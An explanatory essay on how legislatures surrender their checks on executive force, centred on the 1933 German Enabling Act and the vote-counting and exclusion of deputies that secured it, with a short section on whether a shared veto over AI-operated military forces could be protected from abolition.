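# Enabling acts: how legislatures vote away their checks on executive force, and whether a shared veto over AI forces could be protected from the same fate

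## What legislative checks on force are, and how they can be given away

A legislative check on force is any power of a parliament or congress to authorize, fund, limit, review or end the use of soldiers or police by the executive (the president or cabinet and their ministries). In a survey of 49 states, DCAF, the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance, traces these checks to England's constitutional settlement of 1688. It regards the authorization of standing armies, conscription and war taxes as the reason early modern parliaments existed.

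Legislatures have also given up these checks, often by a vote that followed the rules of the time. The best-known way is to pass an enabling act, a law that gives the executive decree power. The executive can then make rules with the force of law without a prior vote of the legislature. A strong enabling act also lets those rules depart from the constitution, as the German act of 1933 did for Hitler's government.

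### The checks and their strength

The strongest check is a vote by the legislature before force is used. *Parliamentary Oversight of International Operations*, a study by Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute for DCAF and the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, found that most of the countries it covered require parliament's approval before troops go abroad, though many exempt some kinds of mission. Bulgaria's National Assembly must approve any use of Bulgarian forces abroad and any entry of foreign troops into the country.

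A legislature can also refuse to fund a military operation. After the US Senate rejected a resolution against the war with Iran in November 2026, Senator Tim Kaine said Democratic senators, who were due to take over the majority in January, were considering what they could do through the next stopgap funding bill (Murray, *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*). The strength of this check depends on how finely the budget is divided. *Parliamentary War Powers* (Dieterich, Hummel and Marschall, 2010) explains that Austria's parliament votes on the whole federal budget at once and the defence budget absorbs the cost of each mission, so members have no formal way to reject the budget of a single operation.

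Austria also illustrates the power to set rules and the power to review. A constitutional law in force since 1997 limits Austrian troops to missions mandated by the United Nations, the European Union or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. A standing parliamentary subcommittee may, by majority vote, demand documents from the defence ministry, except for information whose release could threaten national security. That exception can cover a lot, since governments tend to cite national security in defence matters.

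South Korea's National Assembly used the power to end force on the night of 3 December 2024, after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Under Article 77 of the constitution, the president must lift martial law when a majority of all members of the Assembly demands it. The Korea Times (2025) reported that all 190 members present voted for the demand about two and a half hours after the declaration. The German broadcaster DW reported that special forces were inside the building, staff barricaded the chamber, and lawmakers fought their way past police and soldiers to get in.

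Dieterich and colleagues sorted 25 European parliaments, as they stood in early 2003, into five grades. In the top grade, parliament must approve each use of military force in advance. In the middle grade, parliament cannot block a deployment beforehand but can end one, which is a weaker power because recalling troops is harder than not sending them. In the bottom grade, the government need not inform parliament at all. Austria, Germany and Finland were ranked very strong, and France, the United Kingdom and Greece very weak.

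It is less clear whether strong parliamentary powers restrain governments. Dieterich and colleagues found that countries with strong parliaments took a significantly smaller part in the 2003 Iraq war. But their scoring counts neutrality provisions among a parliament's war powers, so part of the result may reflect a tradition of staying out of wars. Jasutis and colleagues cite a later study of five military missions by Wolfgang Wagner, which found only modest evidence of parliamentary reluctance. Where governments framed a mission as a test of alliance solidarity, as they did with Iraq, alliance politics could override the parliament. A vote lets members refuse a mission, but it can also help the government by letting it share the blame. Jasutis and colleagues also cite Philippe Lagassé's finding that votes on combat missions in Canada strengthened the executive.

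### Three instruments for handing a check over

An enabling act gives the executive power to make law. The German Reichstag passed one on 4 August 1914, at the start of the First World War, so that the government could take economic measures. The Reichstag kept the right to be told of each decree and to annul it, and it continued to legislate. The Weimar Republic's parliament passed a series of enabling acts between 1919 and 1927. Most had an end date but only vague limits on subject, and the cabinet used them for matters as large as the currency reform that followed the hyperinflation. An enabling act's effect on the checks on force depends on its scope. If it covers defence and policing, the executive can rewrite the rules that bound its own soldiers.

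A force authorization is a legislative act permitting the executive to use armed force. The legislature keeps its lawmaking power but gives up one check, the vote before force is used. If the authorization names an enemy, a place and a period, the legislature gives up that vote for one conflict only. An open-ended authorization, of which the US Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) of 2001 is the standard example, lets later presidents begin operations that no member had in mind when voting. *From Delegation to Declaration*, a paper on the design of American war legislation, argues that when Congress authorizes force in broad terms, it typically omits an end date or provides unlimited funding, and that wars then become harder to stop.

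An emergency statute is a standing law whose powers the executive can switch on by declaring an emergency, so the legislature's consent may be decades old. In 1792 Congress let the president call out the militia against insurrections if he first issued a proclamation warning the insurgents to stop. Two years later President Washington issued the proclamation and led the militia against a revolt over the whiskey tax. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) treats this as the start of a pattern in which Congress grants extraordinary authority in advance and the president announces that he is using it. By 1973 a Senate committee counted some 470 such provisions in federal law. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, has identified 137 that may become available when the president declares a national emergency. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers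 and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, points out that the US Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers. Presidents have claimed some as inherent in the office, but Congress created the many specific ones.

The three instruments leave members who oppose the executive with different options. Members can vote against an enabling act or a force authorization when it comes to the floor. When a president invokes an old emergency statute, there is no bill to vote against, so members who object have to assemble a majority to undo something already under way.

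### Declining, delegating and abolishing

A legislature that declines to use a check still has it. In the Iran vote, the Senate rejected a resolution that the House had already adopted, by 48 to 51, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. The resolution would have directed the president to remove American forces from the hostilities. The vote transferred no power to the president, and Democrats, who had forced more than a dozen votes on the war since it began in late February, could still force another. Using a check does not guarantee that it works. Both houses had passed a similar resolution on 23 June, and Murray reports that President Trump ignored it. Administrations of both parties have argued that such resolutions cannot bind the president because they never go to him for signature.

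When a legislature delegates a power temporarily, someone else holds it until a known date. The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970 allowed the US president to impose wage and price controls. When it expired in 1974, Congress recovered the power without having to pass a new law.

Self-abolition is a lawful vote by the holder of a check to end it, as opposed to a vote on whether to use it. For example, a parliament that repeals the law requiring its consent to deployments gives up its chance to refuse later ones. Abdication is the broader term for any decision by a legislature to surrender a power it could have kept. Legislatures also surrender some powers only in part. Dieterich and colleagues note that legislative changes after early 2003 considerably reduced the war powers of Hungary's parliament, while those of the French and Spanish parliaments grew.

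Temporary delegation gradually becomes abolition of the check when the end date keeps being extended or when the people who would have to reclaim the power are gone. The German act of 1933 had a four-year term, and in 1937 a Reichstag made up entirely of Nazis renewed it. The effect of a transfer therefore depends on its legal form and on who will be in the legislature when the power is due back, and whether they will be free to ask for it.

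### The voting rules that stand in the way

Four devices recur wherever lawyers try to make surrender harder.

A quorum is the number of members who must be present for a vote to be valid. The lower house of the Austrian parliament, for example, can vote to dismiss a minister only if at least half its members are present. Quorums prevent a handful of members from acting for the whole. They also let a large enough minority block a vote by staying away, provided the majority cannot change how absentees are counted. South Korea's martial-law clause has a similar effect because it requires a majority of all 300 members, however many attend. The Assembly therefore needed 151 votes that night. If the soldiers had kept another 40 members out, the demand would have failed even if everyone present had voted for it.

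A supermajority is a required share of votes above one half. The same Assembly needed two thirds, or 200 votes, to impeach Yoon later that month and got 204, according to JURIST's *South Korea parliament approves impeachment motion against President Yoon Suk-yeol* (2024). Supermajorities usually protect constitutions, but they can also be used to justify departing from them. The Weimar constitution had no provision for parliament to transfer its lawmaking power to the cabinet, but constitutional scholars accepted the enabling acts of the 1920s because two thirds of the Reichstag had voted for them, the same share that could amend the constitution.

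A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, as happened with the wage and price controls of 1970.

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law, most often by writing it into the constitution. Austria's limits on foreign missions have constitutional rank, so a government with a bare majority cannot repeal them. The extreme form is the unamendable clause, or eternity clause, which no lawful amendment may remove.

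### Ordinary and dangerous delegation

Most delegation is routine, and a modern state could not run without it. Legislatures set up agencies and let them write detailed regulations, and many American states let towns make their own zoning rules. Emergency powers also have a sound purpose, because some crises move faster than a legislature can. The Brennan Center, a persistent critic of American emergency law, calls many of the statutory powers "measured and sensible", though it also lists one for deploying troops to any foreign country. Goitein found surprisingly little abuse of these powers before 2019, except for those over international economic transactions.

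That record may owe more to the presidents than to the statutes. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, counted orders invoking emergencies, excluding those that used the same economic powers, and found that President Trump issued roughly as many in the first year of his second term as any predecessor since 2000 had in four or eight years. Much of this rests on authority that earlier Congresses granted on the assumption that presidents would act in good faith. A delegation can look harmless for decades because its holders are restrained, so its text is a better guide to the danger than its history. Four features of the text matter most.

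*No limit on subject.* Courts can check a delegation by asking whether the executive has gone beyond it. The US Supreme Court did so when it struck down President Biden's cancellation of student loans and, in February 2026, President Trump's emergency tariffs. This works only if the delegation has limits. Diamond describes a waiver in a defence-production law whose only condition is that the president has declared a national emergency. Once that happens, a court arguably has no law left to apply. A grant that covers every subject poses the same problem on a larger scale.

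A legislature can weaken its check on the executive by granting a power with no end date. Opponents must then find a majority to take the power back, often a larger one than granted it, whereas a sunset clause would require the executive to find a majority to keep it. Congress meant to be able to end a national emergency by a resolution that the president could not veto, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling barred that method. Congress must now pass a measure that the president can veto, and it needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

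*Power over the constitution.* An executive that can depart from the constitution by decree can change the means by which the legislature would recover its powers, including elections, the courts and the legislature's own voting rules. The law's other safeguards then last only as long as the executive chooses to leave them alone.

The repeal of an enabling act takes effect only if soldiers and police treat it as binding. An executive that can appoint, dismiss and reorganize them by decree can influence whether they do.

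Any of these features may be defensible in a particular case, and a force authorization gives power over armed force by definition. The risk grows as they combine, because each removes a remedy for the others. A legislature can correct a mistaken grant of power over the army when the grant lapses after six months, but if the grant also lets the executive change the constitution by decree, the executive may be able to remove the expiry date.

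### A shared veto over AI forces

AI forces are military or police systems that can apply force with few or no human soldiers or officers carrying out the orders. Legislatures have never been the only check on force, because the people given orders can also refuse them. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a list of proposals from the research organization Forethought, treats the loss of people who can refuse as one of its main worries. Its example is again South Korea in 2024, where various commanders declined to carry out orders, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something much worse. If machines carry out the orders, whoever can legally withhold those orders becomes a more important check.

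Forethought's suggestions include limiting how much autonomous force one person may command and requiring several parties to authorize its use. A distributed veto is a version of the second idea, in which several separate institutions, such as a legislature, a court and a cabinet, must each consent before anyone may use the force. This is attractive because a would-be autocrat who captures one institution still needs the others' consent.

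The rules for consenting to a use of force may differ from the rules for abolishing the veto over it. Suppose three institutions, including a court, must agree before a drone unit can act, but the requirement rests on an ordinary statute. The legislature could then repeal it by simple majority without the court's consent. American policy on autonomous weapons has even less protection. According to Forethought, it rests on a Defense Department directive, which the executive could rescind at any point. Requiring all three institutions to approve a repeal would formally stop the legislature from bypassing the court, but all three could still lawfully agree to abolish the veto, whether from fear, party loyalty or a sincere belief that the emergency demands it.

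## The 1933 Enabling Act: what it transferred and what became of its safeguards

On 24 March 1933 President Paul von Hindenburg signed a law of five articles that let Adolf Hitler's cabinet legislate without the Reichstag, the German parliament. Hitler had been chancellor for less than eight weeks, and Nazis held a minority of the seats in his cabinet. The drafters had written limits into the law, partly to win over parties whose votes the government needed. By August 1934 the regime had made all of these limits meaningless or discarded them, except for the expiry date, which it later extended repeatedly.

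### The five articles

Article 1 allowed the cabinet to enact national laws, which the constitution had reserved for the Reichstag. This included laws on the budget and government borrowing, covered by Articles 85 and 87 of the constitution (*The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*, English text, German History in Documents and Images). The Reichstag therefore lost control of the budget, including military spending. Lawyers had been arguing about whether an emergency decree could replace the Reichstag's vote on the budget, and Johannes Popitz, a former minister who attended the cabinet as a commissioner, proposed wording that settled the point in the cabinet's favour. The finance minister, Lutz Schwerin von Krosigk, later wrote that he and Popitz had tried to keep the budget with the Reichstag, but Schneider (1953), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, found from the cabinet minutes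 that Popitz had argued the opposite.

Article 2 let the cabinet, acting alone, make laws that departed from the constitution. Until then, an amendment had needed two thirds of the votes in both the Reichstag and the Reichsrat, the chamber in which the governments of the German states voted on national laws. The same article contained the main exceptions: cabinet laws could not affect the Reichstag and the Reichsrat as institutions, and the president's powers were to remain unchanged.

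Article 3 moved the signing and publication of laws from the president to the chancellor, and it exempted cabinet laws from the constitution's rules on legislative procedure. Hindenburg could no longer stop a law by withholding his signature. At the cabinet meeting of 15 March, Alfred Hugenberg, the economics minister and leader of the Nazis' coalition partner, the German National People's Party, asked whether the president would have a part in the new laws. Otto Meissner, the head of the president's office, replied that this was unnecessary and that the president would not ask for it (minutes reprinted in Morsey, *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, 2010).

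Article 4 removed the need for parliamentary consent to treaties that concerned matters of national legislation, and let the cabinet make the rules to carry them out. The foreign minister had wondered whether the Reichstag should still approve treaties. Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister, advised strongly against it because he thought members would debate their contents endlessly.

Article 5 brought the Act into force on publication and set it to expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another cabinet replaced the one in office.

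None of the five articles mentions soldiers or police.

### A familiar device

The act of August 1914 gave economic powers to the Bundesrat, the Empire's chamber of state governments, for as long as the war lasted. Schneider describes the Bundesrat as legislating like a dictator, often on matters only remotely linked to the economy, under a power that the Reichstag had granted willingly.

The act of 13 October 1923 let Gustav Stresemann's coalition take whatever financial, economic and social measures it considered necessary and urgent, while foreign troops occupied the Ruhr and inflation destroyed the currency. A second act, of 8 December, did the same for his successor, Wilhelm Marx. Frick's officials started from these texts, and his proposal of 15 March 1933 copied the December act almost word for word. The new law's official title, the Law to Remedy the Distress of People and Reich,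 also took a phrase from the December act.

By 1933 the Reichstag had also stopped making most of the law. When public order was in serious danger, Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president take emergency measures by decree and suspend seven basic rights. The Reichstag could demand that he withdraw a decree, but from 1930 chancellors without a majority governed through this article. According to Schneider's figures, the Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930, 34 in 1931 and five in 1932, while the president issued 42 emergency decrees in 1931 and 60 in 1932. Many of these decrees authorized the cabinet to add to or even alter them. Morsey thinks this practice, after the enabling acts and emergency decrees of the early 1920s, had accustomed the public to seeing the Reichstag shut out or shutting itself out.

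Hitler made use of this familiarity. While bargaining for the chancellorship in November 1932, he wrote to Meissner that a chancellor in his position should obtain an enabling act with a defined task and a fixed term. At the first meeting of Hitler's cabinet, Meissner suggested such an act, limited to measures against unemployment, which would have needed only a simple majority. Instead, Frick told the cabinet on 15 March that the act would have to permit departures from any provision of the constitution. The ministers still spoke of "ordinances" that day, but the draft they approved five days later gave the cabinet power to pass "laws". Because these could override the constitution, they outranked the ordinary laws of the Reichstag. Schneider sees this, together with the Reichstag's loss of its say over treaties, the budget and borrowing, as the fundamental difference from 1923. Members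 who thought they were voting for another act on the 1923 pattern also expected a shorter term, but Frick asked for four years, the length of a full parliament.

### What became of the safeguards

Hitler assured the Reichstag that his government would use the Act only for vital measures. His cabinet issued 218 laws in 1933 and 190 in 1934. The Reichstag passed seven more laws before the regime fell, and two of those extended the Act.

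Article 2 protected the Reichstag as an institution, but the cabinet could still decide who sat in it. A cabinet law of 31 March cancelled the seats of the 81 Communists. On 7 July Frick cancelled the Social Democrats' seats by ministerial ordinance, although they had voted for Hitler's foreign policy declaration in May. The same ordinance removed the deputies of the small liberal State Party without naming their party. A cabinet law of 14 July then made the Nazi party the only legal one. The Reichstag went on meeting as an audience of Hitler's followers, so the regime could claim to have left the institution alone.

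The Reichsrat disappeared in two steps. On 30 January 1934 the Reichstag unanimously passed a law on the reconstruction of the Reich, with the Reichsrat's unanimous consent. The law, printed in Tschentscher's bilingual *Law About the Reconstruction of the Empire*, abolished the state parliaments, placed the state governments under the national government and, in its fourth article, allowed the national government to make new constitutional law. Two weeks later the cabinet abolished the Reichsrat. The text in Tschentscher's *Law About the Abolishment of the Senate* does not mention the Reichsrat's consent, though Schneider reports that the chamber agreed to this step too.

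The cabinet could not lawfully have abolished the Reichsrat under the Enabling Act alone. The January law made it possible, because the Reichstag and the Reichsrat, the two bodies the Act protected, had passed that law themselves as a constitutional amendment. Two commentators of the time, Kluge and Krüger, concluded that it had lifted the Enabling Act's restrictions. The East German law journal Neue Justiz (1963), which was hostile to them, cites them as examples of compliant jurists. A cable from Berlin in the Auckland Star's *The Reich Supreme* (1934) likewise reported that the government had abolished the chamber as superfluous under the January law. Article 2 restricted only the cabinet, so the two bodies could still give up their own protection. By then their consent was also a weak check, since Hitler's party filled the Reichstag and his government controlled the state governments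 that voted in the Reichsrat.

The Enabling Act reduced the president's powers from the start. Under Article 3, laws enacted by the cabinet no longer needed his signature. He could still issue emergency decrees under Article 48 of the constitution, but only with the chancellor's countersignature. Schneider points out that Hitler could have refused it by arguing that the act let the government deal with any emergency itself. On 1 August 1934, with Hindenburg dying, the cabinet passed a law that merged the president's office with the chancellor's on Hindenburg's death. The text reproduced by the Virginia Holocaust Museum transfers the president's existing authority to Hitler by name. Franz von Papen, the vice-chancellor, is listed as a signatory but later insisted that he had never signed it.

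The Act formally kept its expiry date. The drafters had matched it to the Reichstag's four-year term, so that a new parliament would decide whether to renew the Act. On 30 January 1937 an all-Nazi Reichstag extended it for four years. The Reichstag extended it again on 30 January 1939, well ahead of time, because Hitler wanted the parliament that now included members from annexed Austria to confirm his powers. The new end date, 10 May 1943, left time for an election and for the next Reichstag to meet. On that day Hitler extended the powers by his own decree and reserved the right to ask the Reichstag for confirmation later. Schneider compares this to Baron Munchausen's claim that he pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. After July 1933 the renewal vote was no obstacle to the executive, because nobody could vote out its majority.

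The Act was to lapse on a change of government, and this clause might have ended it within four months. The October 1923 act was to end if the cabinet or its party composition changed, and a tariff law of 1931 named Chancellor Brüning in its clause. Frick had raised the idea of making the 1933 Act depend on the cabinet's existing composition, but the final text referred only to the replacement of the present government by another. When Hugenberg, the leader of the coalition partner, resigned on 29 June 1933 and two new ministers took over his departments, the prevailing opinion was that the government had not changed as long as Hitler remained chancellor. Under the October 1923 wording, Hugenberg's departure would probably have ended the Act. Nobody outside the government could enforce the view that the government had changed.

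The parties also received a promise that was never written into the act. The Centre Party, the Catholic party whose votes Hitler wanted, asked for a small committee that the government would keep informed of its measures. On 20 March Hitler recommended that the cabinet agree, to secure the party's support. The foreign minister suggested putting the arrangements with the Centre in writing, but apparently nobody did. Even a working committee could only have been informed of measures, whereas the Reichstag of 1914 had kept the right to annul the Bundesrat's decrees. The committee reportedly met only three times. Schwerin von Krosigk recalled that when ministers wanted a list of permitted subjects, Hitler told them that the party leaders had asked for no restriction, so the cabinet had no need to be stricter than they were.

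Academic lawyers helped to weaken the Act's limits. Schneider, himself a law professor, admits that the legal literature of the time played down every restrictive clause, on the grounds that the Act should be interpreted by the new constitutional order, not the old one. He thinks the lawyers were swept along by events and tried to give those events a legal order after the fact, rather than that they conspired.

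### Police and army

Hitler's government took control of the police through an emergency decree, before the Enabling Act passed. On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire destroyed the Reichstag's chamber, Hindenburg issued what is known as the Reichstag Fire Decree under Article 48. Its first section suspended, until further notice, the rights to personal liberty, free expression, assembly and association, the privacy of post and telephone, and the limits on searches and confiscation. The police could now hold people without the ordinary legal protections. Schneider found that nobody ever revoked or narrowed the decree, although Meissner later claimed that the president had soon revoked it. Morsey regards the decree as the real constitution of the Third Reich.

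The decree's second section mattered as much for the command of force, because the German states ran their own police. It allowed the national government to take over the powers of a state's highest authorities if the state failed to restore public security, and the national government decided whether a state had failed. In early March it appointed commissioners in nine states that Nazis did not yet govern, including Bavaria, Saxony, Württemberg and Hamburg. The commissioners took charge of the police, which in practice made these states' political leaders dependent on Berlin. In Saxony the commissioner took over the whole government. National commissioners already controlled Prussia, the largest state.

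This affected the Enabling Act, which needed the consent of the Reichsrat. Reichsrat members voted as their state governments instructed, and those governments had just lost control of their police. Meissner had warned the cabinet on 15 March that the bill might meet trouble there, and Hitler had answered that he expected to overcome it. On the evening of 23 March the Reichsrat let the bill pass unanimously and without discussion. The bill formally needed the agreement of two chambers, but the executive had used its control of the police to take over one of them before the vote.

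Hitler gained command of the armed forces only in August 1934, when a law merged the presidency with his office of chancellor. The Weimar constitution had given the president supreme command. The defence minister was among those who signed the law. Until then Hitler had reason to be careful with the military. In 1930, as a witness at the treason trial of three officers, he swore that his movement would seek power only by constitutional means, and years later he said he had chosen the legal route to avoid difficulties with the army.

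The Act also affected officials who carried out orders but commanded no force. Schneider agrees with Arnold Brecht, a senior Prussian official who had represented his government in the Reichsrat, that judges and civil servants would probably have defended the republic against an open coup. Once the president had appointed Hitler and the Reichstag had passed the Act, they saw no choice as officials but to obey. Nobody can test this claim, and officials had an interest in believing it afterwards. But it fits the trouble Hitler took to obtain a two-thirds majority when he already controlled the police.

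### Whether the Act was valid

Critics have attacked the Act's validity under the Weimar constitution both for what it contained and for how it passed.

Whether the Act's content was lawful depends on Article 76, which allowed amendments by two-thirds majorities and named no exceptions. Carl Schmitt, a constitutional theorist who later wrote in support of the regime, argued in 1928 that the power to amend a constitution did not include the power to destroy its identity. On that view the Act was void. The leading commentator, Gerhard Anschütz, rejected the idea as a political wish with no basis in the text, and held that an amendment could change even the form of the state. Richard Thoma, another prominent constitutional lawyer, agreed. Schneider concludes that the content was lawful under the dominant opinion of 1933, although the 1949 constitution has since adopted Schmitt's position on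 this point.

The procedure is more doubtful. The government had kept the 81 Communists out of the chamber, which Schneider calls plainly unlawful. He still thinks lawyers of the day would have checked only the attendance and the vote count. The constitution required 432 of the 647 elected members to attend, and 538 did, of whom 444 voted for the Act. He also denies that fear kept members from voting freely, arguing that the Social Democrats faced at least as much pressure and voted no. This is the weakest part of his case, because the 94 votes against the Act prove that a member could refuse but show little about how many others would have refused if they had been safe.

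Schneider's objection about the Reichsrat is stronger, and he believed that nobody had raised it before. In October 1932 Germany's constitutional court had ruled that national commissioners could not represent a state in that chamber, because it existed to represent independent state governments. Yet on 23 March 1933 commissioners controlled Prussia's 13 votes and Saxony's seven, three short of the 23 needed to defeat the Act. Schneider could not establish from his records whether three more votes were defective, but the government had placed commissioners in eight other states, so the doubt is serious. The deposed Prussian ministers had gone back to the court in February over the loss of their votes, but they gave up their offices four days after the Act passed, and the case went no further.

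After the war, judges had to decide what to do with twelve years of legislation. In January 1947, in a case about the murder of the politician Matthias Erzberger, a French military tribunal held that the parliament that passed the Act had been unlawfully composed. A few months later the higher regional court in Tübingen accepted this but kept the laws that rested on the Act in force by treating them as customary law. Thoma now wrote that the Act was invalid by the standards of the Weimar constitution but valid by the law of a successful revolution. The Federal Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1952 and left open whether the Act had been legal.

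Schneider was uneasy with this reasoning, since it lets anyone who wins a coup make binding law. He thought a new order becomes law only when the people concerned freely accept it, so he gave the Reichstag's vote and Hindenburg's signature great and probably decisive weight. But his own account makes it hard to call that acceptance free, because the government had locked 81 members out of the Reichstag and was instructing at least 20 of the votes in the other chamber.

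## Excluding and coercing legislators to secure the vote

On 30 January 1933, its first day in office, Hitler's cabinet discussed keeping opponents out of the Reichstag. According to the minutes that Morsey reprints, Hugenberg argued that the government should suppress the Communist Party, because the Reichstag could then pass an enabling act. Hitler feared a general strike and preferred a new election. On 5 March the Nazis won 288 seats and their coalition partner 52, which gave the government 340 of 647. It could now pass ordinary laws, but an act that overrode the constitution needed two thirds of the members present. If everyone attended, that meant 432 votes, 92 more than the government had.

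### Who was missing on 23 March

None of the 81 Communists took their seats. Hitler had told the cabinet on 7 March that they would be in custody, and two days later Frick joked in a speech that the concentration camps would give them more useful work to do. Twenty-six of the 120 Social Democrats were also missing. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act* states that the Nazis held all 107 missing Communists and Social Democrats in camps, but Morsey writes that some of the Social Democrats had emigrated. Two members of other parties were also absent, so 109 members did not vote.

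The Social Democrats moved that the Reichstag ask the government to release ten named deputies at once. Johannes Bell of the Centre Party was willing to support this for members in "protective custody" (detention without trial), but not for members who faced prosecution. Nobody had told the house which deputies were in which group, and only the Bavarian People's Party (BVP), the Centre's Catholic counterpart in Bavaria, backed his proposal to ask. The majority rejected the Social Democrats' motion, and the Centre abstained.

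The members who attended met in the Kroll Opera House because fire had destroyed their own chamber. The Nazi leadership sent SS troops to the building and placed men of the SA and SS, the party's paramilitary forces, inside the meeting hall.

### The bargain with the Centre

Göring had proposed on 7 March to tell the Centre that it would lose all its civil servants if it opposed the Act. On 22 March Hitler instead promised the party's chairman, the priest Ludwig Kaas, that he would spare civil servants who belonged to the Centre, leave the judges and the German states alone, keep the Act from affecting churches and schools, and do nothing against the president's will. He also told Kaas that without the Act he would declare a state of emergency and carry out his measures anyway.

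Kaas asked how the public would learn of these promises, and his party sent the chancellery a list of the statements it wanted to hear. Hitler included many of them in his Reichstag speech the next day, but he changed some. The Centre had asked him to deny any threat to the independence of judges. He said instead that judges who could not be dismissed must show flexibility in their verdicts to preserve society. He promised equality before the law to those who did not withhold their support from the government. The passages that Morsey prints beside the party's list contain nothing about the committee the Centre had requested.

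Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor and a Centre deputy, recalled after the war that the party also expected a letter from Hitler promising to undo the Reichstag Fire Decree's restrictions on civil liberties. By his account, Hitler and Frick approved the text orally and said that Kaas would have it before the second reading ended. When the letter did not arrive, members pressed Kaas to announce that they would vote no at the third reading. Hitler and Frick then falsely assured him that a messenger had already delivered it to the opera house.

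Schneider doubts this order of events. Kaas had declared his party's support during the first reading, and the second and third readings together took about four minutes, which left no time for negotiations. Schneider thinks the exchange probably took place in the three-hour break after Hitler's speech. If so, the Centre's conduct is harder to excuse, because Kaas committed his party in public while the letter was still missing. Members were still waiting for it the next day.

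Otto Wels, the leader of the Social Democrats, spoke first after the break. An information sheet from the Bundestag, Germany's present parliament, reprints the passage in which he told the house that elected representatives had never lost so much control over public affairs in the Reichstag's history. He said a government with such power was more dangerous when the press had no freedom either. He closed by greeting the persecuted and telling Hitler that no enabling act could destroy ideas that were "eternal and indestructible". Hitler replied angrily. Kaas then announced the Centre's support, and speakers for the BVP and two small parties followed him.

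### Counting the votes

Göring, who presided, announced 441 votes to 94. A later check of the voting cards raised the yes votes to 444. Some accounts still give 441 because Frick repeated it to the Reichsrat that evening and newspapers printed it the next morning. German History in Documents and Images describes one of those front pages, from the Deutsche Allgemeine Zeitung.

With 538 members present, the Act needed 359 votes for a two-thirds majority. The exclusions lowered the number of yes votes the government needed, but they did not change the outcome given how members voted, because the 444 yes votes also exceeded the 432 needed in a full house. The table below moves the two Catholic parties from yes to no and leaves every other vote as it was.

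| How the Catholic parties vote | Yes votes | 538 present (359 needed) | All 647 present (432 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes, as happened | 444 | Passes by 85 | Passes by 12 |
| BVP no (19 votes) | 425 | Passes by 66 | Fails by 7 |
| Centre no (72 votes) | 372 | Passes by 13 | Fails by 60 |
| Both no | 353 | Fails by 6 | Fails by 79 |

If every member had attended, either the Centre or the BVP, with its 19 seats, could have blocked the bill alone. With the members who did attend, the two parties could have blocked it only by voting no together, and it would then have failed by just six votes.

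Even with the Communists shut out, the Centre could have blocked the bill if the 26 missing Social Democrats had attended. With 564 members present, the bill would have needed 376 votes, and it had only 372 without the Centre.

Given the actual attendance, the government needed 19 votes from outside the coalition, fewer than is often stated, and it got 104. German History in Documents and Images puts the shortfall after the exclusion of the Communists at 31 votes. Based on the seat totals, it would have been 38 if all 566 remaining members had attended.

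### The walk-out that the government feared

Opponents could also have blocked the act by walking out. The quorum for a constitutional amendment was 432 members. If the 94 Social Democrats and the 72 Centre members had left, 372 members would have remained, too few for a valid vote. If the same 166 had stayed and voted no, they would have lost by 372 to 166. A walk-out by the Social Democrats and the BVP would also have worked, leaving 425 members. The Social Democrats could not have done it alone, because 444 members would have remained.

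Frick told the cabinet on 15 March that the quorum would fall to 378 if the Communists did not count as members, because the house would then have only 566. Göring suggested ejecting some Social Democrats from the hall to secure the majority. Schneider objects that Göring had missed the point, since ejections would have made the quorum harder to reach. They would, but they would also have made the two-thirds majority easier to reach. With another 28 opponents gone, 510 members would have remained, still well above the quorum, and the coalition's own 340 votes would have been exactly two thirds.

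On the day of the vote, Göring declared that the Reichstag had 566 lawful members, leaving out the Communists, although the cabinet did not cancel their seats until eight days later. He took two thirds of 566, or 378, as the quorum, then two thirds of that, and announced that 252 yes votes were enough. That figure would have been right only if exactly 378 members had attended. By his reckoning, the Nazis' 288 votes could have amended the constitution without any ally.

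The smaller quorum of 378 would have defeated a walk-out by the Social Democrats and the BVP, but a walk-out by the Social Democrats and the Centre would have left only 372 members. The government therefore needed a second measure. Göring had first thought of taking away the free rail passes and allowances of members who left to break the quorum. On 20 March Frick proposed a more effective solution, changing the Reichstag's rules of procedure.

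The new rule let the president of the Reichstag, Göring, exclude members for up to 60 sitting days if they missed a sitting without leave, or because of an illness that did not really prevent them from attending. Göring himself would judge their excuses. A further clause counted as present every member he could exclude in this way, so opponents who stayed away to prevent a quorum would have counted toward it.

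The Reichstag adopted the rule at the start of the sitting on 23 March, before it turned to the Act. The Nazi member who introduced it admitted that its purpose was to make obstruction impossible. Opponents objected in committee that it amended the constitution. Bell, speaking for the Centre, replied that members could safely agree because that question was for others to decide, and his party voted for the change. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Germany's Supreme Court accepted the majority for the Act and overlooked the absence of the arrested members.

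Schneider argues that the Reichstag abandoned the Weimar constitution with this vote, before it had even debated the Act, because an absent member cannot be present in the constitution's sense. The arithmetic supports his argument, because if the BVP voted yes, the Centre and the Social Democrats could stop the bill only by walking out, and the Centre had just voted to make a walk-out useless. In the end nobody left, and Morsey notes that the government never had to apply the rule. Nobody can tell whether the rule deterred a walk-out or the parties would have stayed anyway.

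### Members present and all members

Under the Weimar rule, an amendment needed the votes of two-thirds of the members present. A government could reach that share by winning votes or by keeping opponents out, and every three opponents it kept out lowered the number of votes it needed by two. With 340 votes of its own, the coalition would have needed 92 more in a full house. It needed 19 more in the house that met, and would have needed none if 28 more opponents had been missing. Only the quorum limited how many opponents it could keep out, which is why Frick and Göring worked so hard to secure the quorum.

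If the constitution had required two thirds of all members, the government would have needed 432 votes however many members attended. Arresting Communist members would not have helped it, because an empty seat would have had the same effect as a vote against. The Centre and the BVP would each have kept the power to block the Act. The Act would still have passed with the 444 votes it received, but the government could have lost only 12 of them, instead of 85.

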